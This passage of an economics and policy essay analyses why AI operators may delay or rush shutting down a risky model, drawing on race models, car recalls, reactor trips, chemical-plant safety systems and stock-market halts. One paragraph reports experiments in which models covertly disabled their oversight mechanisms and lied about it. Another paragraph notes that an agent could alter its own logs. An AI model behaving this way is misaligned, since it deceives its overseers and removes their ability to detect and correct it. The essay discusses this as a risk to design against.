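0.02 × [(1 − *r*) × $150 million + *r* × $20 billion]

If *r* is 10 percent, waiting costs about $43 million and is clearly better. If *r* is 50 percent, waiting costs about $200 million, and stopping now is better for society. Waiting and stopping now are equally good when *r* is about 37 percent.

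The firm has no such break-even point, because stopping at once costs it $240 million and waiting costs it at most $100 million, even if a real danger is certain to strike before the engineers have an answer. So it will ask for more evidence whether or not waiting makes sense for everyone else.

This makes the request hard to judge from outside. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic's objection to that was reasonable, but a company protecting only its revenue would have objected too.

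An operator that is really investigating, rather than making excuses, can say what finding would make it stop and when it expects an answer, and it has people working on the question. It can also restrict the system in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues describe partial measures such as limiting how many prompts users can send or cutting the model off from outside tools. In their night-time scenario, the automatic limit had already cut off most users while the team was still investigating. A partial stop is less disruptive than a full one and lowers the chance that harm occurs before the investigation ends, so an operator that refuses even this has a much weaker case for waiting.

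Perez warns that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, and may misbehave only in ways they would miss. A long period without detected misbehaviour would then be poor evidence of safety. In experiments, models have covertly disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and denied it when researchers asked. An operator that waits for proof of misbehaviour before stopping such a system may be waiting for evidence that the system can hide.

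### Stopping too readily

Because the operator's inequality leaves out users' losses, an operator can also gain from a stop that leaves society worse off. In another invented case, a minor product has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $20 million, and the firm would pay a quarter of it, $5 million. A stop would cost the firm only $2 million, because its customers pay by the year and wouldn't leave over a short outage, but it would cost those customers $60 million. The firm therefore stops the product, and society gives up $62 million to avoid $20 million in expected harm.

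Users' losses can be large. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt businesses' daily operations worldwide, and O'Brien and colleagues note that in some industries people could die. A shutdown may also take away protection. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the June withdrawal after it cut off cyber-defenders.

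O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow a developer to restrict its model in extraordinary circumstances. Such contracts make stopping cheaper for the developer, even when it is unnecessary. They accept that a contract can settle who is liable without removing the harm a stop causes, since customers may neglect their backup systems or build inadequate ones.

Smaller false alarms already happen in ordinary use. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop users' tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic advertised that its new models would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions. Companies evidently know that customers dislike interruptions. Switching loss does some good, because a firm that can lose its customers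 has to take their losses seriously. But in the first invented example, it gives the firm too strong a reason to avoid interruptions, because the firm fears losing $150 million over one that costs its users $60 million.

### The engineer on duty

The discussion so far has treated the operator as a single decision-maker with one set of accounts. In practice, the choice at five in the morning may belong to an engineer on duty who will pay neither the damages nor the switching loss, but who has a job and a reputation to protect. If the engineer stops the system over a false alarm, customers complain and managers ask who took the service down that same day, whereas a missed stop brings blame only if harm follows and somebody traces it back to that decision.

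If the chance of harm is 2 percent, 98 out of 100 stops would turn out to be unnecessary. An engineer who cared only about blame would stop the system only if the penalty for a missed stop were more than 49 times the penalty for a false alarm. If the company traced only half of its missed stops to the person responsible, that threshold would rise to 98 times. Few employers can punish one mistake that much more severely than another. And because a successful stop can look like a false alarm, the engineer can be punished for a stop that prevented harm.

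Engineers also care about the people who might get hurt, and many would stop the system anyway. But making the company pay for all the harm wouldn't be enough if its managers still punished false alarms. The safest choice for the engineer is often to wake a more senior colleague, which takes time and leaves the decision to someone who knows more about the company's finances and perhaps less about the fault.

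Blame can also fall on staff who had little control over the system. Perez discusses the "liability sponge", the human supervisor who absorbs responsibility for an automated system's failures. An engineer who expected this blame might halt the system at every doubtful sign. Frequent alarms have the opposite effect on people who only watch for them. O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff come to assume each new alert is false.

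In the 2023 scenario, the playbook protects the team leader by authorising a shutdown in advance. The paper also cites Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to pause it. These arrangements work only if the company tolerates honest mistakes, because a worker who expects a reprimand for every needless pause will soon stop pulling the cord.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has said it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports. These would take the decision away from the staff on duty, so nobody on the night shift would have to risk their job over a 2 percent chance. But someone would still have to set the threshold beforehand, and a company that loses $240 million with each shutdown has a reason to set it high.

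## How rivals and market concentration change the decision

The firm in the invented example kept a dangerous model running mainly because it expected to lose $150 million in future profit to a rival. A monopolist with the same model would shut it down for three days. Its customers have nowhere else to go, so it would lose only the $90 million in profit, which is less than its share of the expected harm, still $100 million.

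But a monopolist can usually charge more. If this one earns twice the margin on the same sales, three days offline would cost it $180 million, so it keeps the system running. A margin more than about 11 percent above the original is enough for this, because it pushes the cost past $100 million.

Like the first monopolist, rivals can also be better off shutting down if they all have to stop at once, because none then loses customers to another. If every firm's model has the same flaw, each loses $90 million by stopping but avoids $100 million in expected damages. Stock exchanges do this when they halt trading for everyone, but AI companies that tried to arrange a joint shutdown among themselves could face problems under competition law.

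| Market | Cost of stopping to each firm | Choice at a 2 percent chance of harm | Chance of harm above which the firm stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a rival, stopping alone | $240 million | Carry on | 4.8 percent |
| Monopolist, same margin | $90 million | Stop | 1.8 percent |
| Monopolist, twice the margin | $180 million | Carry on | 3.6 percent |
| Rivals halting together | $90 million | Stop | 1.8 percent |

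Concentration therefore removes the loss from customers switching to a rival but raises the profit at stake. In this example the first effect is larger, since a monopolist's margin would have to reach about 2.7 times the original before the monopolist was as reluctant to shut down as the firm with a rival. Even with the original margin, the monopolist would not shut down over a 1 percent chance of harm, though a shutdown benefits society once that chance exceeds 0.75 percent.

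Mergers also raise the cost of a shutdown by making firms bigger. If three such firms became one, a three-day stop would cost the merged firm $270 million. Its decision would depend on whether the harm grows with the number of customers. If a flaw exposes each customer's records, three times the customers means three times the harm, so the firm expects to pay $300 million and stops. If one escaped agent would do $20 billion in damage however many customers the firm had, it still expects to pay only $100 million and keeps the system running.

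### When everyone depends on one provider

In the original example, the stop cost users $60 million. It would cost them more if they had no other model to turn to. Suppose their loss rises to $360 million under a monopoly. Stopping then costs society $450 million, including the monopolist's $90 million in lost profit, and prevents only $400 million in expected harm, so society would be better off if the model kept running. The monopolist still stops the model, because it ignores its users' losses and compares only its lost profit with the $100 million it expects to save by stopping.

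A shutdown can do the most harm to everyone else in markets where the operator has the least to lose, because users there have few alternatives. A sector-wide shutdown has the same drawback. It keeps firms from losing customers to rivals, but only by taking offline every service those customers could have switched to.

A market can also be more concentrated than it looks. A hospital might buy a records assistant from one company and a scheduling tool from another, then lose both in one shutdown because both companies had built on the same model. Two competing models might also run in the same cloud provider's data centres. The number of brands is therefore a poor guide to how many users a given shutdown would cut off, and an operator can't estimate how many if it doesn't know who depends on its model.

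Dependence on a monopolist's model may also lead customers and regulators to press for it to keep running, even when the company would be better off financially if it stopped the model. Sometimes they would be right to do so.

### Models of the race to build AI

Economists have mostly studied this kind of rivalry in races to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their models, a firm chooses how fast to build or when to deploy, but never whether to switch off a product that customers already use.

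*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

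The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, they expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms in the market it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on safety.

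Polborn, one of the three economists, had found a year earlier that having fewer firms is not always safer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, and the least restrained player determines the risk for everyone. Two rivals are the worst case. A single developer is safer, and adding rivals beyond two makes each of them more careful.

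Under Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe falls as the number of players grows, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins a crowded contest, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it. Suppose the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and small advantages matter moderately. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.7 percent with two players, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. If small advantages matter far more, the figures are about 42, 32 and 21 percent. These are the best outcomes the players can sustain. There is also an equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible, since no player gains by being the only careful one.

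*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. Each added lab gives the others another rival whose prize they can take, and each lab then counts a smaller share of the industry's total hazard as its own. Under one assumption about that hazard, every lab races harder as the number of labs grows. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may race less hard as others enter. Total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five in the paper's calibrated cases.

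All three agree that adding a second firm increases the danger, but they disagree about the effect of a third, fourth or fifth. The second firm probably also matters most to a company deciding whether to halt a product, because customers need only one good alternative to leave.

#### Racing towards a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, explains why a developer might deploy AGI even if it expects to lose money by doing so. Suppose the prize for deploying first is $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of two developers $1 trillion. The expected payoff from deploying first is 0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × $1 trillion − $10 billion, a loss of $20 billion. If the developer holds back and its rival deploys first, it gets no prize but still suffers any catastrophe,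 so it expects to lose $100 billion. It therefore deploys first to limit its expected loss.

The expected loss from ruin cancels out, so a costlier catastrophe wouldn't change that choice. With the original figures, a developer deploys at a loss whenever the prize is worth between about $11 billion and $122 billion, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the upper end to $233 billion.

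Tan's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that somebody deploys whether the developer goes first or second. If the developer's restraint led its rival to hold back too, there would be no catastrophe, and the size of the possible disaster would matter a great deal. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. The second is that the winner takes almost the entire prize. As the second developer's share approaches half, the reason to go first disappears.

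Developers race even harder when they distrust each other. If a developer believes its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 85 percent chance, the 5-point difference makes deploying first worth another $50 billion to it in avoided catastrophe. The company most worried about disaster may therefore be the most eager to deploy first.

#### When a firm can afford to slow down

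Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms that care only about profit choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk doesn't fall as the firm moves further above the threshold.

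Only the leader's capability creates risk in this model. A leader that slows to the threshold's pace therefore makes both firms safe until the follower catches up, even if the follower is developing as fast as it can. The leader gives up some of its lead by slowing down.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk, racing is the only strategy that lasts. At medium risk, either racing or pacing can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At high risk, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing by both firms cannot be an equilibrium.

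In the middle range, a firm's decision can depend heavily on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's cases, two firms that start even at the threshold would each be worth about 0.40, relative to current profit, if both paced and 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a small lead would get 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, compared with 0.345 if it raced immediately. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make racing the better choice.

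Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

### From building a model to switching one off

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses keeps its current sales, and a system already past the safety threshold remains dangerous. An operator that shuts down a product loses that product's sales immediately, but if the shutdown works, it also ends most of the danger from the product.

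The finding that a leader may gain by slowing down alone therefore applies only partly to shutdowns. It applies when an operator's product is the only one with a dangerous flaw, because halting that product removes the danger, but it applies poorly when customers switch to a rival's model that has the same flaw.

Tan's result seems weaker for a short stop. A company that stops for three days loses sales and some customers but keeps most of its business, which is a much smaller loss than losing a winner-takes-all race. Most victims would also seek damages from the operator whose system hurt them, so stopping reduces what that operator owes regardless of what its rivals do. Tan's result is stronger if the stop lasts months, or if the company must also stop using the model in its own research and falls behind in development.

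An operator may sincerely believe that customers who leave will end up using a riskier system. If all the dangerous work in the invented example moved to a rival with a 3 percent chance of causing the same harm, stopping would raise the expected harm from $400 million to $600 million. An outsider would want evidence for the 3 percent figure, because every operator has a reason to think its rivals are careless.

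How a firm divides its resources between speed and safety may affect shutdown decisions indirectly. A firm that has put its resources into speed for years probably has worse monitoring and less well-rehearsed shutdown procedures. It could miss a danger that it would have been willing to shut the system down for.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this structure as a central part of the case for racing, and disputes it.

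The invented example produces a prisoner's dilemma when two firms run models with the same flaw. Each firm loses $90 million if both stop, and expects to pay $100 million in damages if both carry on. A firm that stops alone loses $240 million, while its rival gains $150 million in customers and ends up $50 million ahead after expected damages. Each firm therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though each would expect to lose $10 million less if both stopped than if both carried on.

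A change in the harm a firm expects to bear can change the game between it and its rivals. Each pair of figures in the table gives a firm's result, in millions of dollars, if it stops and if it carries on.

| Expected loss to the firm | Rival stops | Rival carries on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, from its own product | −90 or +50 | −240 or −100 | Carry on either way |
| $300 million, from its own product | −90 or −150 | −240 or −300 | Stop either way |
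| $300 million, if either product runs | −90 or −150 | −540 or −300 | Do what the rival does |

With $300 million at stake from its own product, the firm gains by stopping even if its rival picks up every customer who leaves. This is the simplest reply to the claim that competition makes stopping irrational. Stakes of this size are plausible for a valuable company. At a 2 percent chance of ruin, any firm worth more than $12 billion has over $240 million at stake. However, a very valuable company would usually also lose more than this one by stopping.

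The last row is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Both firms prefer stopping together, but neither wants to stop alone, because the rival's product would expose it to the same disaster anyway. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race to superintelligence has this form. It responds to the view that a rival that built the technology in secret would win before anyone could retaliate, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

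According to the essay, that threshold is right only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, building alone stops being worthwhile once the probability of doom passes 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Each side would then hold back if it were sure that the other would, so the difficulty is for each to assure the other. The essay does not show that one side should stop while the other continues.

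*Against racing to AGI* argues more broadly that racing isn't in an actor's own interest, because rapid development leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt, the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and racing makes opponents more likely to race. Any table that treats the rival's choice as fixed leaves out this last effect.

People seem to respond to one another in a simple laboratory version of the race. In each round, players choose between a slower safe step and a faster unsafe one. If they win, having taken unsafe steps could make them lose everything. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-player experiment in which unsafe choices were associated with the opponent's previous move and with being ahead or behind. This finding is only suggestive because it came from exploratory analysis. When Pham and colleagues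 had AI models play in groups of three to five, they found no single effect of adding competitors.

An AI operator that suspects a fault in its system probably faces a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals when the likely harm would fall mostly on outsiders. The harm to the operator itself is then too small to outweigh the customers it would lose by shutting the system down. As that harm grows, the operator may shut down even without an agreement with its rivals, unless it expects one of them to cause the same disaster.

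### What carmakers do

Car recalls show how real firms behave when being the first to withdraw a product looks bad. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Ujjal Mukherjee and four colleagues analysed 3,117 US recalls between 1966 and 2013. They separated recalls that start a cluster from those that follow, using a statistical model developed for events that trigger others. About 73 percent of recalls fell into clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first.

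The University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* gives a more recent example. On August 21, 2017, Ford announced a recall over leaking fuel tank valves. Within days Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses.

Shared suppliers don't explain most of the clusters. One faulty part used by several carmakers could in principle cause a cluster of recalls, but at least one follower recalled the same type of component as the leader in only 81 of the 266 clusters. George Ball, one of the researchers, told the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University that firms were "either consciously or unconsciously" delaying until they could hide among others.

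The stock market gives firms a reason to wait for a rival to recall first. In the study's detailed results, the first firm's shares fell by an average of 0.89 percent relative to their expected return from the day before an announcement to five days after it, and followers' shares fell by 0.22 percent. The first firm's penalty was therefore about four times the followers'. According to the study's abstract, the first firm's penalty is as much as 67 percent larger, but that figure may be a slip, since the gap between the two is 0.67 percentage points.

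For a carmaker worth $30 billion, the sample average, that gap comes to about $200 million. It also fades quickly, and neither group's loss was statistically distinguishable from zero when measured up to 25 days after the announcement. If managers really hold back recalls for this reason, they are leaving defective cars on the road to avoid a few weeks of lower share prices.

The study infers the delays from the timing of recalls. Unlike makers of drugs and medical devices, carmakers did not have to tell their regulator when they first learned of a defect, so nobody could measure how long each firm had waited. A burst of press or regulatory attention after one recall might also prompt other firms to look harder for their own faults.

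Even so, this is better evidence of what a company loses by going first than any of the models provide. AI operators may face a larger penalty than carmakers do, because a company using an AI model may be able to switch providers the same day, while the owner of a recalled car rarely changes brands that week.

About 31 percent of Toyota's recalls set off a cluster, compared with 5 to 9 percent for other firms. The researchers attribute the difference to Toyota's reputation for quality. If AI companies behaved similarly, a stop by a company with a good safety record could make it easier for its competitors to admit their own faults.

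### When the cloud provider is also an investor

A cloud provider can shut down a model it hosts if the developer refuses to, but it is a less independent check on the developer's decision if it owns part of the company. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, and Amazon and Google have done the same for Anthropic.

Suppose a cloud provider owns a fifth of the firm in the invented example and earns $15 million in three days from renting computers to it. If the provider cuts off the model, it loses the rent and a fifth of the firm's $240 million, or $63 million in all, but avoids a fifth of the firm's $100 million in expected damages. That leaves it $43 million worse off. A provider with no stake would lose only the $15 million in rent, so it would take much less pressure from a regulator, or much less worry about its own liability, to make it act.

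Ownership gives the provider the same reasons as the developer to keep the system running. This matters most when the developer is unwilling to shut it down and someone else has to.

Some ties make an investor favor a shutdown. If an investor rents out no computers but owns a fifth of both the firm and its only rival, its stake in the rival gains what its stake in the firm loses when customers switch. That leaves $18 million in lost profit against $20 million in expected damages, so the investor would rather see the firm stop.

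A cloud provider may also sell a competing model. If customers worth $50 million moved to that model, the provider with a one-fifth stake would gain a net $7 million by cutting the developer off. It would then have a reason to act on weak evidence, and the developer would have a reason to suspect its motives even when the danger was real.

A developer can reduce its dependence on any one supplier by running its model with several cloud providers. This protects its customers if one provider fails or abuses its position, but then no single provider can stop the model.

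## Automatic stops in reactors, chemical plants and stock exchanges

Developers, cloud providers and investors can all have reasons to keep a dangerous AI model running. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and stock exchanges partly avoid this problem by making some stops automatic. Engineers usually want automatic stops because people react too slowly, but these stops also take the decision away from whoever would lose money from a shutdown that day.

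### How a reactor trips

A scram, or reactor trip, is a sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor. It usually works by rapidly inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, according to *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual, describes one common design. Each of four separate channels has its own sensors for pressure, coolant flow, power and other variables, and compares their readings with preset limits. If the same variable is past its limit in at least two channels, the system opens circuit breakers to cut power to the coils holding up the control rods, which then drop into the core. High power in one channel and low pressure in another would not trigger a shutdown.

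The two-out-of-four rule, which triggers a stop when at least two of four channels report danger, produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed stops than a single channel. If each channel has a 1 percent chance of reporting a danger that isn't there and a 1 percent chance of missing a real one, and the channels fail independently, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.06 percent and the chance of a missed stop is about 0.0004 percent.

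| Signals needed for a trip | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Either of two | 1.99 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Two of three | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Two of four | 0.06 percent | 0.0004 percent |

A system that requires two of three channels to signal a shutdown already works well, but testing one channel means putting it in a tripped condition, so a single false signal from either of the others shuts down the reactor. With four channels, engineers can bypass the one being tested and still require two of the remaining three.

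Some limits also move with the state of the reactor. In this design, one limit on power stays about 10 percentage points above the current level, up to a maximum of 106.5 percent. The limit drops automatically when power falls, but as power rises, an operator has to decide to raise it by pressing a button repeatedly along the way.

The control rods stay up only while the breakers are closed, so the reactor shuts down if its protection system loses power. American design rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or is disconnected. It must also be separate enough from the ordinary controls to keep working if they develop a fault.

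The figures in the table assume that failures are independent, but a shared fault can disable every backup at once. On February 22 and 25, 1983, both trip breakers at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed to open on the automatic shutdown signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. The manual switch worked partly through a second coil in the breakers, and the NRC then required plants from two manufacturers to connect that coil to the automatic system as well. Salem staff had restarted the reactor after the first failure without recognising that the breakers had failed. Plants must now analyse each unplanned shutdown and establish that a restart is safe.

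A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because radioactive material in the core continues to decay. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this heat is roughly 7 percent of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent an hour later and 1 percent after a day. A reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still gives off about 70 megawatts at first, so pumps have to keep cooling it.

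The automatic stop worked at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. When the earthquake struck on March 11, 2011, all the control rods went into the three running reactors, and emergency generators started when the plant lost outside power. The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake and disabled the generators and seawater pumps, according to *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. All three cores melted, even though the chain reaction had ended before the tsunami arrived.

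### Whether counting shutdowns discourages them

Operators can still trip a reactor by hand before any variable reaches its automatic limit, but the NRC counts these trips against the plant in a performance indicator. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines the indicator as the number of unplanned scrams (trips), manual and automatic, per 7,000 hours of operation over the previous four quarters. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours with three scrams scores 2.6. A fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5, above the threshold of 3 at which the NRC may increase its oversight.

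The industry has objected to this kind of counting for decades. In 1989 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, wrote to the NRC that operators might hesitate to trip a reactor even when they believed a trip was warranted. It had found scrams mentioned in 37 of 61 recent NRC assessments of plants, and compared the pressure on operators to an aviation regulator urging a pilot to fly. INPO also reported that operators had been slow to trip reactors by hand in several events since early 1988, but conceded that it could not directly attribute the delays to NRC pressure. Taylor (1989), replying for the NRC's staff in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, rejected the charge that the indicators were widely misused, though the agency still planned to clarify its guidance.

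In October 2000, the NRC began a six-month test of an alternative measure proposed by the industry, "unplanned reactor shutdowns", which 13 plants reported alongside the existing one. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) found that both measures captured the same eight scrams. But when staff reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000, they judged that the new measure would probably have missed 13 of them. They also concluded that it would not resolve the worry about hesitant operators, so the NRC kept the old measure. Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026), written for an industry group, confirms that the count still includes every unplanned scram.

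Operators still trip reactors by hand. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 779 scrams between January 2011 and November 2026, and operators started 315 of them, or about 40 percent. So the count doesn't stop operators from acting in general, but the list can't include cases where someone should have tripped a reactor and didn't.

The overall trend is also ambiguous. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that yearly scrams since 2020 have been roughly half their level in the measure's first five years. Either fewer faults or more hesitation to shut reactors down would produce that decline. Events that the NRC classes as possible precursors of an accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, so better-run plants are the more likely explanation.

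The deterrent is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it. For the company, it is probably small compared with the cost of the shutdown. Reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor produced nothing in that time and electricity sold for $40 a megawatt-hour, the owner would lose about $10.6 million in sales. An operator worried about a performance review might still care more about the scram count. But hesitating does limited damage when the protection system measures the relevant variable, because the reactor trips automatically once that variable reaches its limit.

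### Shutting down a chemical plant in order

A chemical plant can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and no single action, like dropping the control rods, deals with most of them. The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which automatically bring an industrial process to a safe state. Such a system has sensors, a dedicated computer called a logic solver, and final elements, usually valves.

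Engineers design the automatic stop one hazard at a time. For each safety function, they specify the trigger, the safe state, how fast the system must respond, how many needless trips are acceptable and how staff may reset it. The standard also sets levels of reliability. A function at the lowest level may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, while one at the third level must fail less than once in a thousand.

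For example, two chemicals might react in a vessel and give off heat. If two of three sensors show the temperature above its limit, the shutdown system closes the valve that feeds in one of the chemicals and turns the cooling water fully on. The stirrer keeps running because hot pockets could form without it. If the pressure keeps rising, another safety function might release the contents to a flare to be burned.

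The engineers must also check whether states that are safe individually would be dangerous together. Each vessel in the plant may be safe once it has vented to the flare, but if all the vessels vent at once, they can overload the flare.

In the usual design, electricity or compressed air holds each valve against a spring. If the power or the signal fails, the spring moves the valve to its safe position, so a fuel valve closes and a cooling valve opens. A broken wire therefore causes an unnecessary stop rather than a missed one. Petrie's proposed chips, which stop unless they keep receiving licences, follow the same principle. The principle doesn't suit every function. A system that floods a room with water to put out a fire generally needs power to act, so that a loose wire can't flood the room. The owner then has to provide backup power and monitor the wiring.

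An automatic shutdown stops a plant even if its manager wants to finish the batch. Staff can still bypass a safety function, for instance to repair a sensor, so IEC 61511 also requires controls on bypasses. Without these controls, the manager could prevent a shutdown by leaving a bypass in place.

#### The attack on the shutdown layer

In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and loaded malware that investigators named Triton into the controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but somebody had left the switches in the position that allowed it.

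A mistake by the attackers caused the redundant processors in some controllers to fail a check against one another, so the controllers went into their safe state and shut down the process. If the code had worked, the attackers could have disabled the protection without anyone noticing and then pushed the plant into a dangerous condition. The security company FireEye made the attack public that December.

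Fail-safe design worked here because the intruders caused a fault. It offers much less protection against an intruder who disables the shutdown logic while keeping the power on and the signals normal. Unlike a reactor's coolant, which can't alter the gauge that measures it, a capable AI agent may be able to alter its own logs without outside help. The simplest protection at the Saudi plant would have been the key switch, which no software could turn.

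### Trading halts that bind everyone

US stock exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous closing level. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward, 35 minutes before the market closes. A fall of 20 percent at any hour ends trading for the day.

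Individual shares have their own price limits. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The limits are wider for smaller companies and near the close. If the best available price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

During these halts, an exchange can't choose to stay open and a trader can't choose to keep selling. A fund might want 15 minutes to check whether a rumour is true. If it waits alone and the rumour is true, everyone else sells first and the fund gets a worse price. During a halt nobody can trade, so the fund loses nothing to the others by waiting.

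An exchange that stops trading alone faces the same switching problem as the AI firm in the earlier example, because traders can send their orders to other exchanges. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, while other exchanges kept trading them. The following month, regulators approved pauses for individual shares that applied across all the exchanges.

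Narrow halts can also interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, which is hard when trading in either is halted.

#### When people can see the limit coming

China introduced its own market-wide trading halt in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first trading day, January 4. On January 7 it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening, and it reached the 7 percent limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the mechanism that night, after four trading days.

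The thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, investors knew that a further 2 percent fall would stop them from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do it at once. The Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which the prospect of a halt drives prices towards the threshold.

Hui Chen and three colleagues model this effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow to buy more. Nobody can trade during a halt, so bad news could ruin an investor who has borrowed money. The optimists therefore have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money by the time trading stops, which leaves the pessimists to set the price. Investors anticipate this as the market nears the limit, so prices fall further, become more volatile and are more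 likely to reach the limit than they would be without the halt. The halt can still make investors better off overall if much of the trading it prevents is misguided speculation, but it can make them worse off if they trade mainly to share risk.

Halts can still work despite this effect. The US market hit its 7 percent limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the next limit, 13 percent, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. The wider gap between the American limits may have helped, though four halts in one month are weak evidence.

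A halt that binds everyone removes the penalty for stopping first, but it can give people a reason to act just before it begins. If regulators planned to suspend every advanced AI model after a certain number of serious incidents, companies might report fewer incidents as the count approached the limit, and customers might rush to finish their work.

### Knight Capital and the broker's own limits

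Market-wide halts don't help when a fault at one firm barely moves the index. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software activated a disused function, which kept sending orders without tracking whether they had already been filled.

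Knight had 212 customer orders to fill, but it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, so the old function began running there too.

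Knight bore close to 100 percent of the harm in the earlier inequality, so incentives can't explain this missed stop. It was losing about $10 million a minute of its own money and needed a $400 million rescue within days. Knight had no trigger that would automatically stop its orders. The account that built up the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't linked to anything that could block an order.

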